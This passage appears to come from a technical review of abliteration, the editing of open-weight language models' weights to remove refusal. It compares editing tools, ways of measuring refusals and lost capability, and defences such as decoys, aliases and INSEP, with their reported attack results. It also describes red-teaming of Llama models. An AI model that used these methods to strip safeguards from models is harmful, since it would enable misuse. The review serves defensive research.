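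Other refinements aim to do less damage to the model. The plain edit shortens some rows of the weight matrix, which changes the size of the activations that later layers receive. The matrix in the earlier orthogonalization example had the rows (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 2). Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) turned the two rows of length 5 into (3.2, −2.4) and (−2.4, 1.8), which have lengths 4 and 3. Norm-preserving variants stretch them back to length 5, giving (4, −3) and (−4, 3), but the removal is then no longer exact. For the input (1, 1), the component along the direction was 7 before the edit, 0 after the plain edit and −0.2 after the stretching. Some variants also remove from the refusal direction its component along the average harmless activation, because the model needs that component for ordinary work.

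### Four tools compared

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared Heretic with three simpler tools, which remove a direction without an automated search. Heretic ran on all 16 models in the study, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, while FailSpy's original tool ran on five.

Young measured Heretic's effect on refusals in eight of the models. The KL divergence ranged from 0.043 to 1.646, and between 2 and 54 refusals remained out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B had 24 refusals left at a divergence of 0.056. Models with higher divergence tended to refuse more after the edit, with a correlation of 0.87, which could mean that some models are harder to edit.

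The correlation depends mainly on two models, Qwen2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, whose divergences were above 1.6. No other model exceeded 0.32, and among the other six the correlation is only about 0.3. The Qwen result also does not look like a fixed property of the model. In 2026, Young used a newer version of Heretic to edit Qwen2.5 7B while keeping the divergence within 0.1. The best direction-based edit left the model refusing about 12% of a different set of harmful prompts.

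Arithmetic declined the most among the abilities Young tested. On word problems, Heretic's edit cut the score of Yi 1.5 9B by 18.81 percentage points, from 70.9% to 52.1%. One of the simpler tools raised it by 1.51 points, within the margin of error. Heretic lowered scores by an average of 7.8 points across three models, while two of the simpler tools lowered them by less than 0.3. Yi accounts for most of Heretic's average drop, since Mistral 7B lost only 0.15 points. Young also did not report how many refusals the simpler tools left, so their smaller losses may only mean that they changed the models less.

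### An edit without a refusal direction

Weidmann's newer method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), does not look for a refusal direction. It adds a low-rank update $BA$ to a weight matrix, the same form of change as LoRA, but fits each matrix separately to recorded activations instead of training the model on example answers. Let $Y_g$ be the matrix's original outputs on harmless prompts and $Y_b$ its original outputs on harmful ones. With a tilde for the outputs after the edit, ARA minimises

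$$w_p\,\|\tilde{Y}_g - Y_g\|^2 + w_s\big[\,d(\tilde{Y}_b, Y_g) - w_o\, d(\tilde{Y}_b, Y_b)\,\big]$$

where $d$ is the average distance to the nearest outputs in the other set, and the $w$s weight the terms. The squared term keeps harmless outputs where they were. The bracket pulls harmful outputs towards harmless ones and pushes them away from their old positions. In one dimension, suppose harmless outputs lie near 2 and a harmful one is at 10. Moving it to 4 cuts its distance from the harmless outputs from 8 to 2 and puts it 6 away from where it started, and both changes lower the loss.

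Because ARA works on outputs, it can in principle remove refusal even if refusal involves several directions or none. It could also fit its example prompts too closely and work less well on others. Weidmann says that standard abliteration can usually remove refusals from older models "quite easily" but "tends to be woefully inadequate" for the latest ones, where ARA does best.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

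Young tested Weidmann's claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, none of them Llamas. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA, running 100 trials for each. From each search, he chose the edit that left the fewest refusals with a KL divergence of at most 0.1. He then used WildGuard, a judge model, to identify refusals in the replies to a separate set of 972 harmful prompts.

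The table shows how many percentage points more the newer model refused than the older one. A minus sign means that it refused less.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | Direction-based edits, average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
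| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account well, because direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model than in the older one, while ARA did not. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against it, because ARA lost more of its effect than the direction-based edits did. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused much more than the older one before editing but no more afterwards.

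Chance could explain several of these differences. Heretic's search is partly random, and Young repeated it only for the small Qwen pair. With a new random starting point, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point difference under ARA disappeared. Young ran only one search per method on each larger model, so a difference of 10 or even 20 points could be due to chance. He estimated the noise in two ways, and only the direction-based increase for OLMo exceeded both estimates.

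The choice of prompts also affected the results. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts himself, all requests for malicious code. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's on these prompts, but 7 points lower on the rest. The Gemma average also includes the edit of Gemma 4 that failed outright. Excluding it turns the 4.7-point increase into a 1.1-point decrease.

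Five pairs are too few to establish a trend across generations, particularly when the models in a pair also differ in size, architecture and training. Even the OLMo result shows only that Olmo 3.1 resisted this kind of search under this limit on divergence. A public abliterated version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the prompts, while Young's best edit refused 10.8%. For Qwen3.8 the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%. The public versions diverged further from the original models than Young's edits did, but their average scores on ability tests were within a point of the originals'.

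### Counting refusals

Heretic counts a reply as a refusal if its first 100 tokens contain any of 33 phrases. Phrase counts have misled researchers since the earliest attacks on Llama 2, and an automated search makes the problem worse because it selects the edits with the lowest counts.

In 2025 Young checked a phrase list against a trained classifier on 900 replies from six edited models. The phrase list marked 72.2% of the replies as non-refusals, and the classifier marked 95.7%. Most of the disagreement came from replies that gave a warning and then answered. For an edited Qwen2.5 7B, the phrase list marked half the replies as refusals and the classifier marked none. Many of the 42 refusals counted for that model in the correlation may therefore have been answers with warnings.

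Removing general words such as "illegal" from the list raised its figure to 96.8%, close to the classifier's. Although the two figures were close, the shorter list caught only 28% of the replies that the classifier labeled as refusals.

The larger study found the same pattern. Over 42 edited models, the phrase count and WildGuard gave almost the same average refusal rate, but they differed by an average of 7 points on individual models, in both directions. Young also measured agreement reply by reply, using Cohen's kappa:

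$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 90% of replies refusals, they will agree on 82% by chance, so actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Applied to whole replies, the phrase list had a kappa of 0.73 with WildGuard on unedited models and 0.39 on edited ones.

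WildGuard and a second judge model agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.82, though two judges can make the same mistakes. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which phrase matching scored 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and specially trained judge models about 0.81. This favours judge models over phrase matching, but nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on replies from edited models.

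Checking more of each reply did not bring the phrase list's refusal count closer to WildGuard's. On replies of up to 512 tokens, the phrase list gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mainly because long answers often contain later warnings that the list counts as refusals. About two-thirds of the answers reached the 512-token limit, so neither method assessed their endings. A reply that does not refuse is not necessarily harmful. In the four larger pairs, another judge rated 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

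### Capability losses that the first token misses

Heretic's measure of side effects is also narrow, because it compares the original and edited models' predictions only for the first token of a reply to a harmless prompt. An edit could leave those predictions unchanged and still cause a calculation error fifty tokens later. In the 2025 comparison, Heretic's edit of Mistral 7B had a higher divergence than its edit of Yi (0.317 against 0.248) but did almost no harm to Mistral's arithmetic.

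Young therefore also measured divergence over whole replies. He took the original model's own answer $y$ to each harmless prompt and calculated how much less likely the edited model found it, averaged over the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log P_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{edit}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Across 56 edited models, changes in ability barely correlated with divergence at the first token (−0.03) but correlated moderately with divergence over the whole reply (−0.48).

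The largest loss came from an attempt to fix a weakness in direction-based editing. Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number in the output of every attention and MLP part before adding it to the residual stream, which can bring back part of the direction that the edit removed. For example, the output (4, −3) has no component along the direction (0.6, 0.8), but doubling the second number gives (4, −6), which has a component of −2.4. Young corrected for this, and refusals on Gemma 4 31B fell from 40.4% to about 20%. But the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 53 points, even though the edit stayed within the limit on first-token divergence.

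Most edits did far less damage. In the main experiments, the average change over five ability tests was between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The five tests did not include TruthfulQA, on which all the models edited by Arditi and colleagues had lost points. In an informal test of an abliterated Qwen3.5 27B with about 216,000 downloads, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.8% on general knowledge and from 40.3% to 34.5% on TruthfulQA.

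*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a drop of 7.1 points on TruthfulQA and changes of at most one point on three other tests. Courts have a legitimate use for such an edit, because criminal cases contain material that chat models tend to soften or refuse. The edit reduced the share of summaries with sanitised content from 12.3% to 3.7%, but it also raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 14.5% to 55.5%.

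### Optimism and political bias

Abliteration can also change answers to questions that a model never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models bet on whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the following week. The models read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcripts and made 21,600 decisions covering 18 weeks. The unedited models never refused.

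The abliterated Gemma 4 bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original model, and the abliterated Qwen3 did so 7.4 points more often than its original. Neither edited model showed any skill at prediction. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to argue against their own decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. This does not fit the explanation that the edit simply removed caution, which should have raised confidence in both models.

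The same developer made both edited models, so the shift towards optimism may partly reflect that developer's procedure. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) cautions that published derivatives may differ from the original in compression, chat template or training as well as in refusal. Fafuła found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so he discarded the results and reran the model with the original template.

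Some people choose uncensored versions of Chinese models to avoid political censorship. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested whether abliteration achieves this on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and based the scoring on Taiwan's constitution and the documented record of 1989. Ko gave the models pairs of opposing statements and scored each pair as the probability of a "yes" to Taiwan's side minus the probability of a "yes" to Beijing's.

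The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused in 23 of 27 answers about 1989, and the abliterated version never did. The average score on Taiwan's status also rose after abliteration, for example from −0.07 to +0.20 in traditional Chinese characters. But the abliterated version still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified characters and 0.80 in English. It also kept using official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were neutral.

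The script in which a question was written affected the answers more than abliteration did. Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, agreed with the same statement about Taiwan with a probability of 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China and 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Abliteration changed Bolt's average scores by at most 0.06. It made Bolt more likely to say "yes" to both sides but Qwen less likely to say "yes" to Beijing's statements, so the optimism in Fafuła's study does not fit both results. The remaining bias is more likely due to views learned from the training text, which stay in place because the edit removes a direction and adds no new information. A four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position raised the abliterated Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

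### Complying and succeeding

An edited model may agree to a task and then fail at it. *Ablating Safety* (2026) tests models on security work, measuring compliance with refusal classifiers and correctness with sandboxes and unit tests. According to Young, removing a single direction in that study raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but correctness only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to add a common database vulnerability to 70 safe pieces of Python code. Such examples could help train programs that detect flaws. Three automatic checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything any checker flagged. The table shows percentages first for the 20 longer web applications, then for the 50 short snippets.

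| Model | Refused before editing | Succeeded before editing | Succeeded after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 / 7 | 32 / 50 | 25 / 48 |
| 7B | 73 / 5 | 22 / 94 | 90 / 89 |
| 14B | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 97 |

Abliteration cut refusals to almost nothing at every size, but it did not help the smallest model, which had seldom refused. That model often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. The task was narrow and the models came from one family, so the size at which models can do the task will differ for other tasks and model families. Before the edit, the largest model had a success rate of zero only because it refused, so a developer who tested only that version could have concluded that it was unable to do the task.

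## 2024 to 2026: training models to keep refusing after ablation

Developers cannot stop people from editing a downloaded model, but they can try to train it before release so that it still refuses after the edit. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, notes that this protection is useless if the attacker has an unprotected copy and can edit that instead. New defences therefore cannot protect the Llama models that people have already downloaded, although researchers use those models to test ideas for future releases.

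Since 2024, researchers have trained models to refuse without the refusal direction, spread refusal over longer replies, misled attackers about where the direction lies, and removed the difference in activations that attackers use to find it.

### Training refusals that survive the edit

Fine-tuning can train a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), from 2024, removes the direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model can reduce its loss on harmful requests only by learning another way to refuse. Young cites a fall in ablation's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. DeepRefusal, from 2025, removes the direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals. According to Young, it cut attack success by about 95%. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training follows the same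 principle.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulate the weight edit itself. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), calculates a refusal direction at every layer, tries editing each layer in turn and picks the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the edited weights and $\theta$ the originals, and let $C$ be the average of $-\log$ probability over the tokens of a reply, so that a high $C$ means an unlikely reply. Leaving out a small constant, ART minimises

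$$-\log C_{\tilde\theta}(y^-) + 2\,C_{\theta}(y^+)$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer $y^-$ becomes less likely in the edited model. The second falls as the safe reply $y^+$ becomes more likely in the original model. The program computes the first term's update on the edited weights but applies it to the original weights, which the developer will publish.

Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma 3 1B with BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. After only 200 training steps, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, and of abliteration combined with a prefill from 96% to 67%. The model also began to refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

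Extended-refusal fine-tuning, published in 2025, replaces the usual stock phrases with longer refusals to spread the refusal signal over many tokens. Young reports that abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 10% after this training, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

The evidence for extended refusal and DeepRefusal is limited because it comes from their own developers. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations and found that the extended-refusal team had tested one ablation attack on three models and compared their method with no rival defences. The DeepRefusal team also tested prefills and prompt attacks, but only one form of ablation. The larger comparisons of 2026 include neither method.

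All of these methods leave harmful and harmless requests far apart in the activations. An attacker can therefore calculate a new direction from the released model, perhaps with different prompts or at a different layer, that the training may not have covered.

### Hiding the direction behind an alias

Truong's method, AMRA (abliteration mitigation via refusal aliases), moves the refusal signal to somewhere less obvious. It changes the matrices that write to the residual stream. With a single direction $\hat r$, the change to a matrix $W$ is

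$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W + a\,\hat r^\top W$$

The first two terms are weight orthogonalization, the same edit an attacker would make. The third term writes the removed signal back along a random vector $a$, which Truong calls an alias. In the earlier example, a matrix wrote (5, 5, 3), which had a component of 7 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and removing that component left (0.8, −0.6, 3). With an alias of (0, 0, 0.5), the third term adds 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 to the third coordinate, and the output becomes (0.8, −0.6, 6.5).

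The alias alone would not trigger refusal in later layers. AMRA therefore also corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream, so that they respond to the altered activations roughly as they did to the original ones. It uses no fine-tuning.

On Llama 3 8B, the gain was small. Truong measured refusal with a score that is not a percentage. Ablation lowered the undefended model's score from 10.03 to 5.69 and the defended model's from 10.24 to 7.85, leaving the defended model only 2.16 points higher. On Gemma 2 9B, the defense raised the score after ablation much more, from −16.01 to −1.31, but this was still far below the unedited model's 7.12. The defense also lowered Gemma's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 56.2% to 33.6%.

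These scores do not measure how many harmful requests the ablated models would answer. Truong also lists attack success rates, but these presumably describe the models before ablation, because the rate for both undefended models is 2%, far too low for models that have lost their refusals. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that a more sophisticated search might find the alias.

### Decoy directions

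*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger decoy signal. An attacker who uses difference-in-means looks for whatever differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. If the decoy differs more than refusal does, the calculated direction will point mainly at the decoy.

The team rewrites a few neurons in the MLPs, choosing ones whose output weights are so small that the model will hardly miss them. Each rewritten neuron reads the activation's component along the refusal direction, $a$, and writes along a decoy direction at right angles to it. The amount it writes is

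$$s\,\beta\,a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $s$ and $\beta$ are adjustable strengths. The function $\sigma$ is close to 0 when $\beta a$ is well below zero and close to 1 when it is well above. The neuron therefore writes almost nothing for most harmless prompts, and for harmful ones it writes an amount that grows with the square of the refusal component.

With the earlier averages of 4.8 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones, and both strengths set to 1, the neuron writes about 22.9 for the average harmful prompt and 0.02 for the average harmless one. The two groups now differ by 5 along the refusal direction and by about 22.8 along the decoy, so the attacker's direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the real refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on this overlap for attackers who calculate several directions. The proof does not guarantee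 that the model will keep refusing, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

Decoys in random directions only lowered ablation's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 72.3%. The team got the rate down to 1.8% by optimising the decoys against a simulated attack. In each round, the program recalculates the direction an attacker would ablate, removes it and adjusts the decoys so that the removal changes the model's predictions as little as possible. Another part of the loss rewards refusing from the first word. Without it, the model could learn to start by agreeing and then refuse mid-sentence.

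One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics card, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the rival methods. Ordinary ablation had an average success rate below 10% across six model families.

The table compares decoys with four trained defences on Llama 3 8B. The first column of figures gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered without any attack. The other columns give attack success rates in per cent, and the Heretic column gives the best of 200 automated edits.

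| Defence | Harmless prompts answered | Ordinary ablation | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Representation rerouting | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8 | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| ReFAT | 60.4 | 4.4 | 85.3 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Decoys | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, fine-tunes a model to divert its internal representations when it processes harmful content. RepBend also reshapes the representations, and latent adversarial training trains the model to withstand deliberate changes to its activations.

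Every defence in the table stopped ordinary ablation most of the time, but ReFAT and latent adversarial training gave almost no protection against Heretic. Both also made the model refuse many harmless prompts. RepBend did best against Heretic by a wide margin. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal over many weights, which makes it harder for a weight-level search to get around than an edit to a few neurons. The main advantage of decoys is that they need few resources.

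### Attackers who try again

An attacker who suspects a decoy can remove it and look for the next direction. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this with up to eight rounds. In round $t$, the attacker calculates a new difference-in-means vector $d_t$ while all the earlier directions are switched off, then subtracts whatever it still shares with them:

$$v_t = d_t - \sum_{j<t} \big(\hat v_j^\top d_t\big)\,\hat v_j$$

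The attacker adds the resulting direction to the list and removes the whole list at once.

No defence held up well. Over the eight rounds, the attack's highest success rate was 58% against RepBend, 60% against ReFAT, 65% against a version of the decoy defence designed for this attack, and 75% against representation rerouting. Conversation scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, also fell. After eight rounds the decoy model scored 5.82 and the ReFAT model scored 4.01, so some of ReFAT's apparent resistance came from poor replies.

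Adding more decoys can protect better against attacks that remove many directions, but it leaves each decoy weaker. If the decoys have a limited total strength $B$, the $k$th strongest can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so eight equally strong decoys would each have about 35% of the strength of a single one. In one experiment, dividing the rewritten neurons into four groups that responded differently raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of removing 16 directions at once from 5% to 2%. A developer therefore has to guess which attack is more likely.

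Collecting more prompts did not help the attacker much. Success stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts of each kind rose from 32 to 1,024, because the decoy biases the estimate and more prompts don't correct a bias. Searching for the rewritten neurons by their alignment with the calculated direction worked only partly, since that direction was misleading.

Removing several directions at once, as Piras and colleagues did, can also break representation rerouting. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation poses another problem for decoys because it never calculates a refusal direction. Young warns that defences built around the estimate of that direction may lose their value against such methods. This is plausible but untested, since Muhamed and colleagues used the older, direction-based form of Heretic.

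### Removing the difference that attackers measure

INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan published in November 2026, tries to leave difference-in-means with nothing to find. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that the attacker would calculate. Let $p$ be an activation's component along that direction. INSEP measures how far apart the two groups are by the ratio

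$$s = \frac{\big(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}}\big)^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

The numerator is the squared gap between the two averages. The denominator is the sum of each group's spread around its own average. A large gap matters less if the groups are spread out enough to overlap.

With averages of 4.8 and −0.2 and a variance of 2 in each group, the ratio is 25 / 4, or 6.25. If training narrows the gap between the averages to 0.5 without changing the variances, the ratio falls to 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06. Dividing by the spread also keeps a model from lowering the ratio just by shrinking all its activations, because halving them divides both the top and the bottom by four.

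Each training step starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The program selects the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, recalculates the direction and adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the ratio. The complete loss is

$$\lambda_s \frac{s}{s_0} + \lambda_r R + \lambda_c C + \lambda_p P$$

where $s_0$ is the ratio before training. The other terms make the model keep its original refusals ($R$), keep its original answers to harmless prompts ($C$) and refuse even after a compliant opening ($P$), which is the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

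INSEP closes the gap between harmful and harmless requests along only one direction, so the model can still tell them apart, which it must do to refuse selectively. In Llama 3.2 1B, a score based on the attacker's direction ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that also accounted for how activations vary still ranked them correctly 99.9% of the time after training.

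Both results are possible because difference-in-means ignores how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by only 0.2 along some dimension, and activations within each group vary by about 0.01. A classifier can separate the groups perfectly on that dimension, but the gap contributes little to the overall difference between the averages.

An attacker might then remove the direction that the better classifier uses. Brugere and colleagues tried this, using another classifier to score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1. On the undefended model, removing the better classifier's direction gave a harm score of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for the difference-in-means direction. Both attacks failed on the INSEP model, with scores of 0.036 and 0.032. The better classifier's direction apparently reflects what a prompt is about more than whether the model will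 refuse it, which fits earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

### Eight models, five attacks and seven defences

The team compared INSEP with six other defences, retraining every defence on eight models from six families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They tested five attacks: prefilling and four that edited the weights, namely ordinary ablation, a variant that accounts for the average activation on harmless prompts, the multi-direction method of Piras and colleagues, and Heretic.

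The team combined harm and usefulness in a single score:

$$(1 - H) \times \min(c,\ q,\ 1 - o) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{m}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the harm score, $c$ is the share of replies that are coherent, $q$ is the share that address the question, and $o$ is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. The last factor is the share of the model's general-knowledge score that it keeps. Taking the minimum means fluent text cannot make up for refusing everything.

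The table shows averages over the models. The last column uses the most successful attack on each model instead of the average of all five attacks.

| Defence | Average harm | Combined score | Score under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
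| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Aliases (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the best combined score on every model, but it scored lower on Mistral 7B (0.629) and Phi-4 (0.734), where it refused about 22% of harmless prompts. Without the prefill attack, INSEP still came first on average and on seven of the eight models, so its lead does not depend only on its training against prefills. ART narrowly beat it on Mistral 7B.

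ReFAT did worse than no defence, which is hard to reconcile with its result on Llama 3 8B in the decoy study. Muhamed and colleagues used a published ReFAT model for that result, while Brugere and colleagues trained their own versions with default settings on other models. ReFAT may not transfer well, or it may need careful tuning for each model. The decoy study's result on Mistral 7B is consistent with this, since ablation still succeeded 57.6% of the time after the team trained that model with ReFAT.

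The effect of representation rerouting also varied by model. It lowered the harm score under ordinary ablation from 0.452 to 0.100 on Llama 3.2 1B but barely changed it on Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.801 to 0.797.

INSEP's results are impressive, but its designers ran the comparison, chose the scoring formula and drew the attackers' prompts largely from the same collections as the training prompts. A test on Llama 3.2 1B reduces the concern about prompts, because an attacker who used a separate collection still reached a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

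INSEP trains on activations at the final token of the prompt, which leaves a clearer weakness against attackers who search several positions for the best direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. When attackers could search five positions, the worst harm score on Llama 3.2 1B rose to 0.328, still below the undefended model's 0.795. Training on all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

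The INSEP team did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues do, or one who repeats the search for directions over several rounds. The repeated search broke every defence in the decoy study, so INSEP's lead over the older methods may not last. The decoy method came out too late for the INSEP comparison, so nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

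### Low harm from a damaged model

Any reply that does not help the requester, including nonsense, counts as safe under a harm score. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3.2 1B had an average harm score of 0.003, the lowest in the INSEP study, but it refused about 86% of harmless prompts. With aliases, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. Both methods would have ranked ahead of INSEP on harm score alone.

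Brugere and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose by training Qwen2.5 7B with INSEP but without the term that preserves answers to harmless prompts. Harm fell under every attack, but the share of coherent replies also fell, from 100% to 59%. Accuracy on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions fell only from 78.2% to 68.1%, so that test alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

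Evasive replies are harder to classify. The ART model responded to 163 of 500 harmful prompts by claiming not to understand, often while offering to help. A search for refusal phrases counted these replies as compliance, while a judge model counted them as refusals. To test whether the model would comply if pressed, the team followed each reply by asking it to continue or by repeating the request. It never gave a harmful answer and nearly always repeated its earlier reply word for word. However, the model had similar trouble with ordinary questions. ART's loss may be partly responsible, because it makes harmful answers unlikely after an edit but doesn't teach the edited model what to write instead.

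The choice of attack matters as much as the measure of quality when testing a defence. Latent adversarial training had an average harm score of 0.003 under prefilling and 0.506 under Heretic, so testing only with prefilling would have made it look almost perfect. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier abliteration defences and found that none had been tested against more than one kind of ablation in its own paper.

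Tuning can also hide a weakness. The team tried 100 settings each for INSEP and four other methods on Qwen2.5 7B, choosing them by results under two of the five attacks. The combined score of representation rerouting rose from 0.459 to 0.763, but ordinary ablation, which was not used in the tuning, still produced a harm score of 0.824 on that model. Averaging over the five attacks made it look much safer than it would be against someone who tried them all.

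The results also vary by chance. The team trained each defence three times and ran most of the attacks three times on each version. On Qwen2.5 7B, the combined score for aliases was 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, so a single run could have made the method look much better or worse than it did on average.

A fair test therefore lets attackers recalculate directions on the defended model and choose the best layer, token position and strength for each. Evaluators also check whether the model still writes coherent, relevant replies, answers harmless requests and keeps its knowledge, and they repeat both the training and the attacks. No published evaluation does all of this. Brugere and colleagues measured quality and random variation more thoroughly, while Muhamed and colleagues used a more persistent attacker.

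### Defences against fine-tuning

Some developers have focused on a different threat, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples. Tamper-resistant training (TAR) simulates several steps of such an attack during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still tends to refuse. SEAM is designed to make the attack ruin the model, by training the weights so that changes that would improve harmful answers point in the opposite direction from changes that would improve harmless ones.

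Neither method prepares a model for an edit that involves no training. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues abliterated protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They edited one layer at a time at three strengths, which made 96 edits, and counted a request as a success if any of the edited models complied. On BeaverTails, the attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and between 79% and 98% of the time against four defences designed to resist fine-tuning, including TAR (83%) and SEAM (98%).

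Scoring the best of 96 edits favors the attacker, because a person who publishes an abliterated model has to choose one. The same paper reports a second test on BeaverTails with a different judge, in which at least one of the 96 edits succeeded on 73% of requests against SEAM and 26% against TAR. A single edit, chosen in advance on other prompts, succeeded on 58% and 6%. SEAM is therefore vulnerable even when the attacker must choose one edit, while the result for TAR depends on the test. TAR also cut the model's general-knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so at least part of its resistance may come from the model being less capable.

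Conversely, protecting a model against ablation does not stop fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time. When ART was combined with TAR, the rates were 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning, the best balance in the study. Kuo and colleagues conclude that attackers will find a way around any defence that suppresses harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model.

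Brugere and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their ranking because it did not distinguish between defences. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.727 with no defence and 0.717 with INSEP. Its scores with the other defences were all within 0.07 of the undefended score.

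## 2023 to 2026: what Meta, model hosts and governments have done

No training method yet guarantees that a downloaded model will keep refusing harmful requests after someone edits it, so developers, hosting sites and governments have also used licence terms, separate filters, takedowns and limits on what a model learns. Meta has tried several of these since 2023, and in 2026 it stopped publishing the weights of its most advanced models.

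### What came with Llama 2, 3 and 4

Before Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to make it misbehave. Meta's Llama 2 paper reports that testers initially found 1.8 prompts per person per hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model break the safety policy. That rate fell to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining.

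These testers made their attacks through the user's messages, as did the people who later tested Llama 3. They hid requests in role play or hypothetical scenarios, or escalated gradually over a conversation. Asking Llama 3 to add warnings and disclaimers helped other attacks succeed. Meta's paper calls this a form of "response priming", and it resembles prefilling, except that Llama 3 still wrote the first words of its response.

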